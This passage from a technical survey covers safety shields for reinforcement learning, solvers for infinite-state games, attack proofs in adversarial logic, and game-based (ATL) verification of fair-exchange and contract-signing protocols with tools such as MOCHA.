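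*Follow the STARs* (Anand, 2025) presents a shield that enforces liveness without a fixed deadline. The shield uses strategy templates, which can require a system to make certain moves repeatedly without specifying when. A parameter, adjustable at run time, controls how strongly the shield pushes the system towards these moves. The tests used a mobile robot whose specification could also change during operation.

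### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy (its strategy) to collect more reward. It has to try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know, which is dangerous outside a simulation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues were the first to put a shield between such an agent and its environment, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

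One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it may reopen, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield needs no information about energy use. The whole game has 602 states.

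Alshiekh and colleagues also tested two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Synthesis took at most 2 seconds where they reported a time. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielding didn't reduce the reward in any experiment, and the shielded agents learned faster in most. But a post-shield has to stay in place after training, because it corrects every unsafe action the agent proposes, and the agent may never learn to stop proposing them.

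*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) connects shield synthesis to standard learning software. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shielded agent avoided the adversary consistently and soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and its reward stayed low. Their tool lists every state, which restricts it to small models.

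Safety often depends on more than the current position. A car that moves 4 cells per step and can reduce its speed by only 1 at each step needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells to stop. If it is five cells from a wall, it can no longer avoid a crash, although a car parked there is safe. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields for limits on speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and further derivatives. They prove that a shield for a limit on the k-th derivative needs to remember at most the last k positions, and that some games require all k.

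The number of possible histories grows quickly with k, so the algorithm handles the limit on speed first, then the limit on acceleration, and so on. At each stage it discards every history that loses under the earlier limits. On a grid of about 65,000 positions with four limits, this took 24 seconds, while a method that considered all the limits together did not finish within the 60 seconds allowed. The advantage disappears when the early limits exclude few histories.

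When positions and actions are real numbers, a shield can reach a state where it finds no safe action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to verify before deployment that this cannot happen. In a navigation task and a simulation with several agents, the shields ensured safety without lowering the success rate.

### Late observations

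Sensors and networks cause delays, so a shield may have to act on old information. It must then permit only moves that are safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. Suppose the shield for the buffer of capacity 3 receives only the buffer's content from before the latest additions. If the buffer was empty then, it may now contain up to two messages, so the shield must require the controller to remove at least one. With current information, the shield would let the controller remove nothing if the environment had added at most one message. The delayed shield still keeps the buffer safe, but it interferes more.

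*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) solves such games and gives two rules for choosing a correction that is likely to prevent further interference. One rule favors the state that tolerates the longest delay, and the other favors the state farthest from danger. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes tests of these shields in the driving simulator Carla.

### Permitting a small probability of failure

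Sometimes no strategy rules out failure, or the only ones that do are useless. For example, a drone in gusty wind can avoid all risk of crashing only by staying on the ground. Probabilistic shields therefore use a stochastic model of the environment and permit some risk.

A common method computes the probability of failure for each action, assuming the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's tool works this way. However, the threshold limits each decision separately, and the risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

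Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no general method can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, each side has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the permitted probability of failure is 1/2. An agent that would take the fatal exit only on the left is acceptable, and so is one that would take it only on the right. A shield observes only the side on which the agent arrives, so to avoid interfering with either agent, it must permit the fatal exit on both sides. It then also permits an agent that takes the fatal exit on both sides and always fails.

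Heck and colleagues' shield keeps the guarantee but accepts some unnecessary interference. It initially permits only the safest actions, then adds a riskier one if every policy it would then permit stays within the limit. In the example, it can permit the fatal exit on one side but must refuse it on the other from then on.

The shield can learn from recorded runs or while the agent operates, but if it learns while the agent operates, it may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would allow the fatal exit on whichever side the agent arrived, and the agent could always fail.

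The table shows their results for an agent trained without regard to safety in two drone-delivery models, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. The limit on the probability of failure was 20%.

| Shield | Failure, smaller model | Actions permitted | Failure, larger model | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 91.2% | all |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
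| Threshold for each action | 24.0% | all | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Updated between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The threshold for each action worked well in the larger model but had no effect in the smaller one, and a designer could not have relied on it in either model. Heck and colleagues measured how many of the agent's actions each shield permitted, but did not measure how much reward the agent lost. The shield that is updated between runs answered at least 700 queries per second in all their models, compared with at least 2,200 for the shield that permits only the safest actions.

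### The model of the environment

All these guarantees hold only if the real environment behaves as the model permits. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins as soon as the environment violates the model, so the shield may then permit any action. Similarly, a program whose specification is an implication may do anything once the assumption fails. If the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can cause an overflow even with the shield in place.

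Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model unavoidable, since without one there is no way to know which actions are dangerous. But they say the model can be coarse, with bounds on the inflow, for example, rather than exact physics. Pranger and Könighofer suggest that a designer who doubts the probabilities in a stochastic model can let an adversary make the random choices. The guarantee then no longer depends on the probabilities, but the shield will usually permit fewer actions.

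Another response is to learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a finite automaton of the environment while the agent trains. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating a probabilistic model and the shield computed from it. Such a shield can't reliably block a danger that the data do not yet show. It may also block a harmless action because of a wrong estimate, which the agent can correct only by overriding the shield and trying the action. Heck and colleagues note that their shields could provide provable safety with a learned model, but only if the model's accuracy is also formally guaranteed.

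## Programs with unbounded data

The games so far had finitely many positions because each had a fixed capacity or number of clients. Ordinary programs often have no such limit. An integer can keep growing, a queue can hold any number of messages, and a heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs, can hold lists of any length. Without a fixed capacity, the buffer game has infinitely many positions E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. Real memory is finite, but a 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so treating it as an unbounded integer is more practical.

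No algorithm can determine the winner of every such game. Two counters that a program can increase, decrease and compare with zero are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so even a game in which neither player has a choice can encode the halting problem. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) mentions some decidable classes, such as games played with a single stack, but many practical problems lie outside them. Most tools therefore use methods that give correct answers but may run forever.

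### An attractor that never stops growing

Suppose an unbounded buffer contains x messages, the sender has stopped, and the program removes one message per round. The program must empty the buffer, and it can do so from every x. A tool can't list infinitely many positions, so it represents sets of them by formulas. The attractor computation starts with x = 0, and after n steps the formula is x ≤ n. Each step adds only one value, so the computation never ends. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) reports that the tool GenSys-LTL has this problem on one specification, where it generates x ≤ 1, x ≤ 2, x ≤ 3 and so on without ever covering all x ≥ 0.

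In an example by Heim and Dimitrova where the environment also has a choice, the program must bring x down to 42 or less. In each round, the environment picks an integer i, and the program either adds i to x or subtracts it. If i is 0, the program wins immediately. The program can lower x in every round by choosing the right sign, but the attractor computation again adds only one value at a time. Without the rule for 0, the environment could pick 0 forever and win from every x above 42. The game would still contain loops that lower x, but such a loop is useful only if the program can force it whatever the environment picks.

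### Abstraction into finitely many predicates

Predicate abstraction replaces the value of x with a few yes-or-no facts. For the buffer, we can start with the single fact "x = 0". Removing a message from a non-empty buffer may or may not empty it, and the abstract game lets the environment decide which. This gives the environment more power than it really has, so if the program wins the abstract game, it also wins the real one. Here the environment wins the abstract game by always choosing that the buffer stays non-empty.

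The tool then checks this counter-strategy against the real game, where it fails because a buffer with one message is empty after one removal. The tool rules it out by adding the predicate x ≤ 1. But the environment can now keep x above 1 in the abstract game, so the tool adds x ≤ 2, and the refinement, like the attractor computation, never ends.

Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2023), in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-state Arenas*, solve this problem by also adding liveness facts to the abstract game. For the buffer, one such fact is

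G F down → G F up,

where "down" and "up" mean that x decreases or increases in the current round. A number that can't fall below zero can decrease infinitely often only if it also increases infinitely often. The environment can now no longer claim that the buffer stays non-empty while the program keeps removing messages. The program wins the abstract game, which an ordinary LTL synthesis tool can solve.

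Their tool, sweap, also represents the predicates compactly. For example, x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the integers into four intervals, which need two bits instead of three. Fifteen such predicates need four bits. This compact representation reduces the complexity of solving the abstract game from doubly to singly exponential in the number of predicates.

Abstraction can also fail when the environment should win. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026), in *sweap*, give a two-phase example in which the program must keep x below 10 throughout. In the first phase, the program raises or lowers x by 1 each round, and it must eventually end the phase with x at least 0. In the second phase, the environment adds any number to x each round, so it can win by adding 10.

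In the abstract game, however, the environment must also report correctly whether x ≥ 0 after every round. The program can take x a million steps below zero and back, so the environment would have to count the steps to report correctly. No finite set of predicates is enough to do this. The 2026 version of sweap can therefore let the program choose the reports. The environment still wins by adding 10, whatever the program reports, so it has a finite counter-strategy. On a set of 95 problems, this change let sweap solve 12 that it otherwise could not.

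### Acceleration by a ranking argument

Heim and Dimitrova keep the attractor computation but let it add infinitely many states at once. They use acceleration lemmas, which have three parts. For the buffer, these are:

- a base, x ≤ 0;
- a step, x′ < x, where x′ is the value of x one round later;
- a conclusion, which here contains every integer x.

By the lemma, a play that starts in the conclusion reaches the base if every round takes a step. The lemma holds because a sequence of integers can't decrease forever and stay above 0.

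Before applying the lemma, the tool checks that the attractor already contains the base and that the program can force a step from every other state in the conclusion. For the second check, the tool cuts the loop open and solves a small game, which the program wins if it returns to the start of the loop with a smaller x. In the buffer game, the program does this by removing a message, so the tool adds all values of x to the attractor in a single round. In the game with the input i, the program chooses the right sign. If the environment may send 0 without losing, the check fails and the tool can't apply the lemma.

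Proving that the program wins some games takes more than one decreasing number. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example with two counters, x and y. In a slightly simplified version, the program must bring y down to 0. If x is at most 0, or if the environment permits it, the program subtracts 1 from y, and the environment resets x to any number. Otherwise the program subtracts 1 from x. The program wins because x can decrease only finitely many times before each reduction of y.

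The plain attractor computation does even worse here than in the buffer game. From y = 2, the environment can make the rest of the play arbitrarily long by choosing a large x at the next reset. No round of the computation adds such a state, so even infinitely many rounds cover only the states with y ≤ 1.

Neither counter gives a sufficient lemma by itself, since y doesn't decrease in every round and the environment can increase x. The 2026 method combines them, so that a step either lowers y, whatever happens to x, or lowers x without raising y. To allow such combinations, the method adds to each lemma a fourth part that describes rounds that make no progress but don't undo earlier progress.

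The method can also store an argument and reuse it for similar targets. This reduced the running time on one Büchi game from 190 to 108 seconds, but on some other problems computing the arguments took longer than the time saved by reusing them. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games* (2024) uses a finite abstraction to find smaller sub-games and then solves them by acceleration.

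### Reduction to constraint solving

A third approach describes the winning region by logical constraints and gives them to a general solver. Kura and Unno (2026), in *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics*, explain it with a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x is 0. Let X be the set of integers from which the loop ends. Then

X(x) ↔ x = 0 ∨ X(x − 1).

The smallest set that satisfies this equation is the set of non-negative integers, which is the correct answer. But the set of all integers also satisfies it, even though the loop never ends if it starts at −1. To exclude such false solutions, the solver looks for a set X and a relation R with

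X(x) → x = 0 ∨ (X(x − 1) ∧ R(x, x − 1)),

where R must be well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite chains. One solution is to let X(x) mean x ≥ 0 and R(x, y) mean x > y ≥ 0. Since X contains 100, this proves that the loop ends when it starts at 100. For a fixed R, the constraints are equivalent to constrained Horn clauses, a restricted form of implication for which efficient solvers exist.

In a game, the constraints must hold for some choice by the program and for all choices by the environment. Kura and Unno extend the method to parity objectives by replacing R with a relation whose infinite chains all satisfy the parity condition. A solution to the constraints then gives a memoryless winning strategy.

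Constraint methods often restrict the form of the solution in advance. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026), for example, looks for a strategy given by a single polynomial. A strategy that distinguishes several cases may then need a polynomial of high degree.

### How the tools compare

The main tools for these games support Booleans, integers and, in some cases, real numbers. To use them for a program with a queue, a designer has to describe the queue by numbers such as its length. The table shows how many problems each tool solved in two tests from 2026.

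| Tool | Input | Method | January test, 239 problems | May test, 266 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rpgsolve | games with arithmetic, objectives up to Büchi | acceleration | – | – |
| Issy | games and temporal formulas, also combined | acceleration | 191 | 176 |
| Issy with combined lemmas | same | acceleration | 195 | – |
| sweap | its own format; since May 2026 also those of Issy and rpgsolve | abstraction with liveness facts | 20 (of 206) | 223 |
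| MuVal | fixed-point equations | constraint solving | 84 | – |
| MuValPPM | fixed-point equations | constraint solving with parity relations | – | – |

Heim and Dimitrova, who develop Issy, ran the January test, and the developers of sweap ran the one in May. The test conditions explain much of the difference. The January test allowed 6 GB of memory, while the current version of sweap needs at least 40 GB by default. The earlier version also did not support unbounded inputs, so an automatic translation spread each input over several rounds. Of sweap's 206 runs, 127 ended in an error or ran out of memory.

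The May test allowed 64 GB of memory and required Issy to produce a program for every realizable specification, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. The developers ran two configurations of sweap on each problem and counted the better result. On this evidence, Issy is the better choice when memory is limited and a yes-or-no answer is enough. If the designer also wants to know why a specification is unrealizable, sweap is better, because Issy doesn't produce counter-strategies.

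A tool can determine that a problem is realizable and still fail to produce a program for it. In *Issy*, Heim and Dimitrova (2025) report that their tool found 130 problems realizable but produced C programs for only 106 of them. They also compared two ways of finding acceleration lemmas. The original method from rpgsolve solved 62 of 95 games, while a new one that measures the distance to the target solved 89.

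Kura and Unno tested MuValPPM on verification problems, most of them about whether a program terminates. It solved 986 of 1,222 termination problems, compared with 1,016 for MuVal and 811 for a third solver, MuStrat. Each solver solved some problems that the other two did not, and together they solved 1,066. MuValPPM is therefore more useful as an addition to the older solvers than as a replacement.

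### Proving that an attack exists

One can write a particular opponent as a program and prove that it can succeed, instead of looking for a program that beats every opponent. Vanegue's *Adversarial Logic* does this to determine whether an attacker can exploit a known bug. The target program and the adversary run in parallel and exchange values over channels, and the adversary knows only what it receives over them or can infer from that. The adversary's code contains an assertion that is true when the attack has succeeded.

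The logic extends Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, in which a proof shows that every state satisfying Q is the result of some run from a state satisfying P. This reverses the usual direction of program proofs, which show that every run from a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q. If Q describes a successful attack, a proof in incorrectness logic therefore guarantees that a real run leads to it, with no false alarms.

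Vanegue's main example is a server with a secret number between 0 and 255. A client sends a guess, and the server replies that the guess is correct, too large or too small. These replies let an attacker find the secret by binary search. If the secret is 160, the guesses are 255, 127, 191, 159, 175, 167, 163, 161 and 160. Nine guesses are enough for any secret.

One rule of the logic lets the adversary draw conclusions from the replies, for example that the secret is below 191. Another rule can be used to prove that the loop can reach a successful guess, and the proof doesn't have to go through the guesses one by one. Vanegue notes that a proof using this rule shows that an attack exists but is not enough to construct it.

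Such a proof may guarantee little, as the client program in Vanegue's paper shows. If the secret is 255, the client's first guess is correct, so a successful run exists. But the client adds 1 each time it halves its step, so the step never falls below 2. If the secret is 160, the client ends up alternating between 159 and 161 forever.

An attack proof is thus much weaker than a winning strategy for either side:

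| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Attack proof | This attacker beats this program in at least one run |
| Winning strategy for the environment | One attacker beats every possible program |
| Winning strategy for the program | This program beats every attacker that the model allows |

An attack proof shows that one program is faulty, but another program may still satisfy the specification. Failing to find an attack doesn't show that a program is safe. With unbounded data, the search for an attack and the search for a winning strategy may both run forever without giving an answer.

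An attack proof also doesn't show how serious the attack is. Suppose we repair the server so that it replies only "correct" or "wrong". An attacker can still guess the secret on the first try, so an attack proof exists for the repaired server too. Such a guess is possible against any server that admits everyone who sends the secret. A more useful specification would limit how quickly an attacker can guarantee success. This takes up to 9 guesses against the original server and up to 256 against the repaired one.

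## What groups of participants can enforce: alternating-time logic and fair exchange

A contract-signing protocol has at least two participants who don't trust each other, a network that may delay their messages, and usually a third party that settles disputes. To verify such a protocol, we need to know what each participant can enforce alone and what several can enforce together. For example, Bob may be unable to cheat Alice alone but able to if he also controls the network. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express such questions for any coalition, meaning a group of players who choose their strategies together.

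### The exchange problem

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the text of a contract and want to exchange signatures over a network. Whoever signs first risks getting no signature in return. No deterministic protocol can remove this risk without a trusted third party. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (Chatterjee and Raman, 2010) attributes this result to Even and Yacobi.

The third party could collect both signatures and then hand them out, but it would have to take part in every exchange. In an optimistic protocol, Alice and Bob exchange signatures directly and contact the third party only if something goes wrong. The direct exchange has four messages:

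1. Alice promises to sign.
2. Bob promises to sign.
3. Alice sends her signature.
4. Bob sends his signature.

If a message doesn't arrive, Alice can ask the third party to abort the exchange, and she gets an abort token. Either Alice or Bob can also ask it to resolve the exchange by issuing a replacement for the missing signature. Non-repudiation protocols, such as those for certified e-mail, work similarly, except that Bob gets proof that Alice sent a message and Alice gets proof that he received it.

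### Concurrent games and coalitions

A concurrent game structure is a game graph with a finite set of players and a set of states, each labelled with the basic facts true in it. In each state, all players simultaneously choose one of their available moves, and the combination of choices determines the next state. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has more than one available move in each state.

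The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the players in coalition A have strategies, one for each of them, such that every run from that state satisfies φ whatever the other players do. In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ comes with exactly one temporal operator, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p, but p may itself contain further coalitions. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, give an example with three players:

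⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X (p ∧ ¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩G p).

It means that a and b can together make p true in the next state, and that c alone can't keep p true from then on.

ATL* extends ATL by allowing any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so it can express the questions from the earlier sections. If A is empty, nobody chooses a strategy, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that φ holds in every run, which is the model-checking question. If A contains only the program, the formula means that the program has a winning strategy for φ. If A contains all players, it means that some run satisfies φ.

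Games with simultaneous moves are not always determined, as matching pennies shows. So even if a group A can't enforce φ, the other players may be unable to prevent it.

### Computing what a coalition can force

The algorithm for ATL uses one basic operation. For a coalition A and a set S of states, let C_A(S) contain the states from which A can force the next state to be in S. A state belongs to C_A(S) if the players in A have a combination of moves that leads into S for every combination of moves by the others. If p holds in the states P and q in the states Q, then

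- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p holds in C_A(P);
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p holds in μZ. P ∪ C_A(Z);
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p holds in νZ. P ∩ C_A(Z);
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) holds in μZ. Q ∪ (P ∩ C_A(Z)).

The fixed point for F is an attractor, and the one for G is the winning region of a safety game. For a formula with nested coalition operators, the algorithm starts with the innermost subformula, labels the states where it holds, and then treats that label as an atomic proposition.

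One example is a known attack on the Asokan-Shoup-Waidner (ASW) certified-mail protocol. The table gives a simplified model that starts after Alice's promise. We write sigA for "Bob has Alice's signature" and sigB for "Alice has Bob's signature".

| State | Situation | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice has promised | Bob | 2 (promise), 6 (ask the third party to resolve) |
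| 2 | both have promised | Alice | 3 (sign), 5 (ask the third party to resolve) |
| 3 | Bob has Alice's signature | Bob | 5 (sign), 4 (refuse) |
| 4 | Bob has refused to sign | Alice | 4 (wait), 5 (ask the third party to resolve) |
| 5 | both have signatures | nobody | 5 |
| 6 | Bob has Alice's signature, Alice has nothing | Alice | 6 |

In state 6, Alice can contact the third party, but it can only invite her to resolve the exchange. Resolving it requires Bob's promise, which he never sent.

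The protocol is fair to Alice if Bob can't reach a state in which he has her signature and she has no way to get his:

¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩F (sigA ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB).

The algorithm first computes where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB holds. It starts with state 5, adds states 2 and 4, where Alice can move to state 5, and then adds state 3, where both of Bob's moves lead to states already in the set. It doesn't add state 1, because Bob can move from there to state 6. Of states 3 to 6, where Bob has Alice's signature, only state 6 is outside the set and therefore unfair. Bob can force it from state 1, so the protocol isn't fair. If the third party instead sent signatures to both parties whenever it resolved an exchange, Bob's request in state 1 would lead to state 5, and the formula would hold.

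Each fixed point takes time proportional to the number of transitions, so the whole algorithm takes time proportional to that number multiplied by the length of the formula. But if 20 players each have two moves, a single state has more than a million transitions, one for each combination of moves. Models therefore usually describe the moves compactly, which makes the problem NP-hard when the number of players isn't fixed. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) determines its exact complexity. The tool *CGAAL* (2023) avoids building the entire game by starting from one state and one formula and exploring only the parts that matter for the answer. It distributes this work over several processes.

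Model checking for ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time, as is LTL synthesis, which is a special case. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds the requirement that a coalition's strategy keep a long-run average above a threshold while enforcing a temporal objective. For a single average, this doesn't raise the complexity. A coalition may have a strategy for each requirement but no single strategy that meets both, and the same difficulty arises in fair exchange.

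### Fairness, timeliness and abuse-freeness

*Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, states the three main requirements in ATL. Here "Net" stands for the communication channels, which are modeled as players. An honest participant may make only the moves the protocol permits, while a dishonest one may send any message it can compose.

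| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness for honest Alice | ¬⟨⟨B, Net⟩⟩F (sigA ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB) | Bob and the network can't get her signature and leave her unable to get his |
| Timeliness for honest Alice | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (stopA ∧ (¬sigB → ¬⟨⟨B, Net⟩⟩F sigA)) | She can reach a point where she can stop, and if she has no signature from Bob by then, he can't get hers later |
| Abuse-freeness for honest Bob | ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (proof ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (aborted ∧ ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩F sigA)) | Alice can't reach a point where she can choose between completing and aborting the contract, and can prove something to an outsider |

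*Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, introduced abuse-freeness. Suppose Alice wants to sell a house to Charlie. Without this property, she could start signing a contract with Bob, show Charlie that Bob is committed, and abort the contract with Bob if Charlie raises his offer.

A designer can't prevent Alice from ever having this choice. Chadha and colleagues recount an earlier theorem that if one signer prefers to wait for some time before contacting the third party, the other will at some point have the power to decide the outcome. Abuse-freeness therefore requires only that nobody can prove they have this power. Garay and colleagues achieve this with a kind of promise called a private contract signature. Bob's promise convinces Alice and the third party, but Alice could have forged it, so she can't use it to prove anything to Charlie.

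No property of single runs can express abuse-freeness. Consider two protocols in which the contract is either completed or aborted after the promises. Alice makes this decision in the first protocol, and Bob makes it in the second. If the runs record only what happens to the contract, both protocols have the same two runs. They therefore satisfy the same LTL formulas, although Alice can choose the outcome only in the first. A single run can't show this power because it contains only one of the two outcomes.

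Fairness is different, since it can often be reduced to a property of single states. Chadha and colleagues compare the following two conditions, where ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G means "in every reachable state":

- strategic fairness, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (sigA → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB);
- invariant fairness, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (stopA → (sigA → sigB)).

Invariant fairness alone is too weak. In a protocol where Alice sends her signature, Bob should reply with his, and Alice may stop only when she has it, Alice waits forever if Bob never replies. The invariant holds because she never stops without his signature, but Bob has cheated her.

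The two conditions are equivalent if Alice always has a strategy that ensures she eventually stops. Suppose the invariant holds and Bob has Alice's signature. If Alice follows her strategy until she stops, Bob will still have her signature, so by the invariant she will have his. Conversely, suppose strategic fairness holds and Alice has stopped while Bob has her signature. She must have a strategy to get his, but she can't receive anything after stopping, so she already has it.

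This equivalence is useful in practice. When an invariant fails, a model checker can print a run that leads to the bad state, but a failed ATL formula generally has no single run as a counterexample.

### What MOCHA found

Most of this work used MOCHA, a model checker for ATL that Alur, Henzinger and colleagues presented in 1998. Users describe each player with commands, each consisting of a condition and an update. In Chadha and colleagues' model, for instance, an honest signer may quit only if it has not contacted the third party and has neither sent nor received a promise, while a dishonest signer may quit at any time. The third party has only one move in each state, so it can't favor either signer.

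Channels need separate assumptions. An unreliable channel may never deliver a message, while a resilient one must deliver it eventually, but with no limit on the delay. The usual assumption is that the channels between signers are unreliable and those to the third party are resilient.

In *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, Kremer and Raskin (2002) used this approach to check two contract-signing protocols. They found the definition of abuse-freeness ambiguous and proposed a stronger one. They extended the analysis to several non-repudiation protocols in *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols* (2003). Melissen (2013), in *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis*, reports that they found flaws in three protocols, including ASW certified mail, and that a protocol by Kremer and Markowitch satisfied the fairness formula.

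Protocols for more than two signers are much harder to check by hand. Chadha and colleagues studied one by Garay and MacKenzie. It has 20 messages and 14 possible recovery requests for three signers, and 41 messages and 36 possible recovery requests for four. Its third party must sometimes overturn an earlier decision to abort. Otherwise, a dishonest signer could obtain an abort token, continue with the exchange anyway and leave an honest signer without a contract.

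With four signers, three of them can exploit this rule to cheat the fourth:

1. A dishonest signer asks for an abort at the start, gets it and continues with the exchange.
2. Another dishonest signer later asks the third party to recover the contract. The third party refuses, but the request causes it to put the honest signer on an internal list.
3. The honest signer also has to ask for recovery, and the third party refuses because of the list.
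4. The last dishonest signer asks for recovery, and this time the third party overturns the abort.

The dishonest signers then have the honest signer's contract, while the honest signer has nothing. Chadha and colleagues found one such attack by hand, from an error in the published proof of correctness, and seven more with MOCHA's help. They redesigned the protocol's abort and recovery procedures, and MOCHA found no fairness problems in the new version.

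| Protocol | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou–Gollmann optimistic non-repudiation | Kremer and Raskin | flawed |
| ASW certified mail | Kremer and Raskin | unfair |
| Markowitch–Kremer, several parties | Kremer and Raskin | flawed; an improved version is fair |
| Kremer–Markowitch non-repudiation | Kremer and Raskin | fair |
| Garay–MacKenzie, three signers | Chadha and colleagues | fair, but with a correctable problem in abuse-freeness |
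| Garay–MacKenzie, four signers | Chadha and colleagues | unfair |
| Baum-Waidner–Waidner, two to five signers | Chadha and colleagues | no flaw in fairness or timeliness |

The Baum-Waidner–Waidner protocol also overturns aborts, but follows a simpler rule. Its third party overturns an abort only if it can infer that everyone who received an abort token has continued dishonestly.

A positive result in this table covers only the order of messages in one run of the protocol, for a fixed number of signers. The models represent each message by a yes-or-no variable and contain no cryptography. Chadha and colleagues note that an attacker who eavesdropped on the channel to the third party could cheat an honest signer even in the three-signer version. Their model excludes this attack because the protocol's designers require that channel to be private.

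### An attacker with unlimited messages

A more realistic attacker can take messages apart, combine the pieces and send the results to anyone. These messages can be arbitrarily large, so the attacker has infinitely many possible moves, which a finite-state tool such as MOCHA can only approximate. Kähler, Küsters and Truderung (2007), in *Infinite State AMC-Model Checking for Cryptographic Protocols*, investigated whether an algorithm can check game-theoretic requirements against such an attacker. They used the alternating-time μ-calculus, which adds arbitrary fixed points to the one-step operator and is more expressive than ATL*.

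The problem is undecidable if honest participants may ignore messages that fit the protocol, or if the attacker can send messages to honest participants over secure channels that deliver with a delay. Ruling out both cases is not a severe restriction, because honest participants in real protocols normally react to every message that fits, and the attacker can still use secure channels that deliver without delay.

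Under these restrictions, the problem is decidable for formulas in which every coalition containing the attacker is under an odd number of negations and every coalition without the attacker is under an even number, or the reverse. The fairness formula has this form when Bob is the attacker, because his coalition is under one negation and Alice's is under two. According to Kähler and colleagues, all the properties that Kremer and Raskin formulated belong to this class. Later work from Kiel showed that abuse-freeness of contract-signing protocols is also decidable.

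Deciding these formulas is complete for nondeterministic exponential time or for its complement, depending on how the negations are arranged. The result applies only to honest participants whose rules form finite trees, so it covers a bounded number of protocol runs.

### Synthesizing an exchange protocol

Chatterjee and Raman asked whether synthesis could have produced a protocol, instead of checking a finished one. They started with participants who may send any message they can compose, and looked for rules to restrict them. Alice, Bob and the third party each have a goal in LTL. Alice's goal is to send her promise and then either get Bob's signature, or get an abort token while Bob never gets her signature. Bob's goal is similar. The third party must answer requests and treat both the same way, so it may not give one of them a signature and the other an abort token.

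Whether a fair-exchange protocol exists depends on how each participant expects the others to behave. If everyone must achieve their own goal against completely hostile opponents, no protocol exists. For example, suppose Alice and Bob have exchanged promises. Alice asks the third party to resolve the exchange and gets Bob's signature. She then asks for an abort, and the third party sends abort tokens to both. Bob is now bound by the contract but doesn't have Alice's signature.

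In this run, however, the third party violates its own goal by issuing both a signature and abort tokens. Chatterjee and Raman check all of Bob's possible moves and find that whenever the others defeat him, at least one of them also fails to meet its own goal. Much of the difficulty comes from treating the third party as an opponent. If its behavior were fixed in advance so that it always answered the first request by sending Alice and Bob the same kind of reply, Bob could protect himself against a hostile Alice by asking it to resolve the exchange.

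Requiring only that all goals hold when everyone follows the rules is too weak. In one protocol that meets this requirement, Alice and Bob exchange promises, and then each separately asks the third party to resolve the exchange and gets the other's signature. But Bob can ask for a resolution immediately, without sending his promise. He then gets Alice's signature, and she can't get his because she doesn't have his promise. This is the ASW attack from the six-state example.

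Assume-guarantee synthesis assumes that participants attack others only if they can still achieve their own goals. It imposes two requirements:

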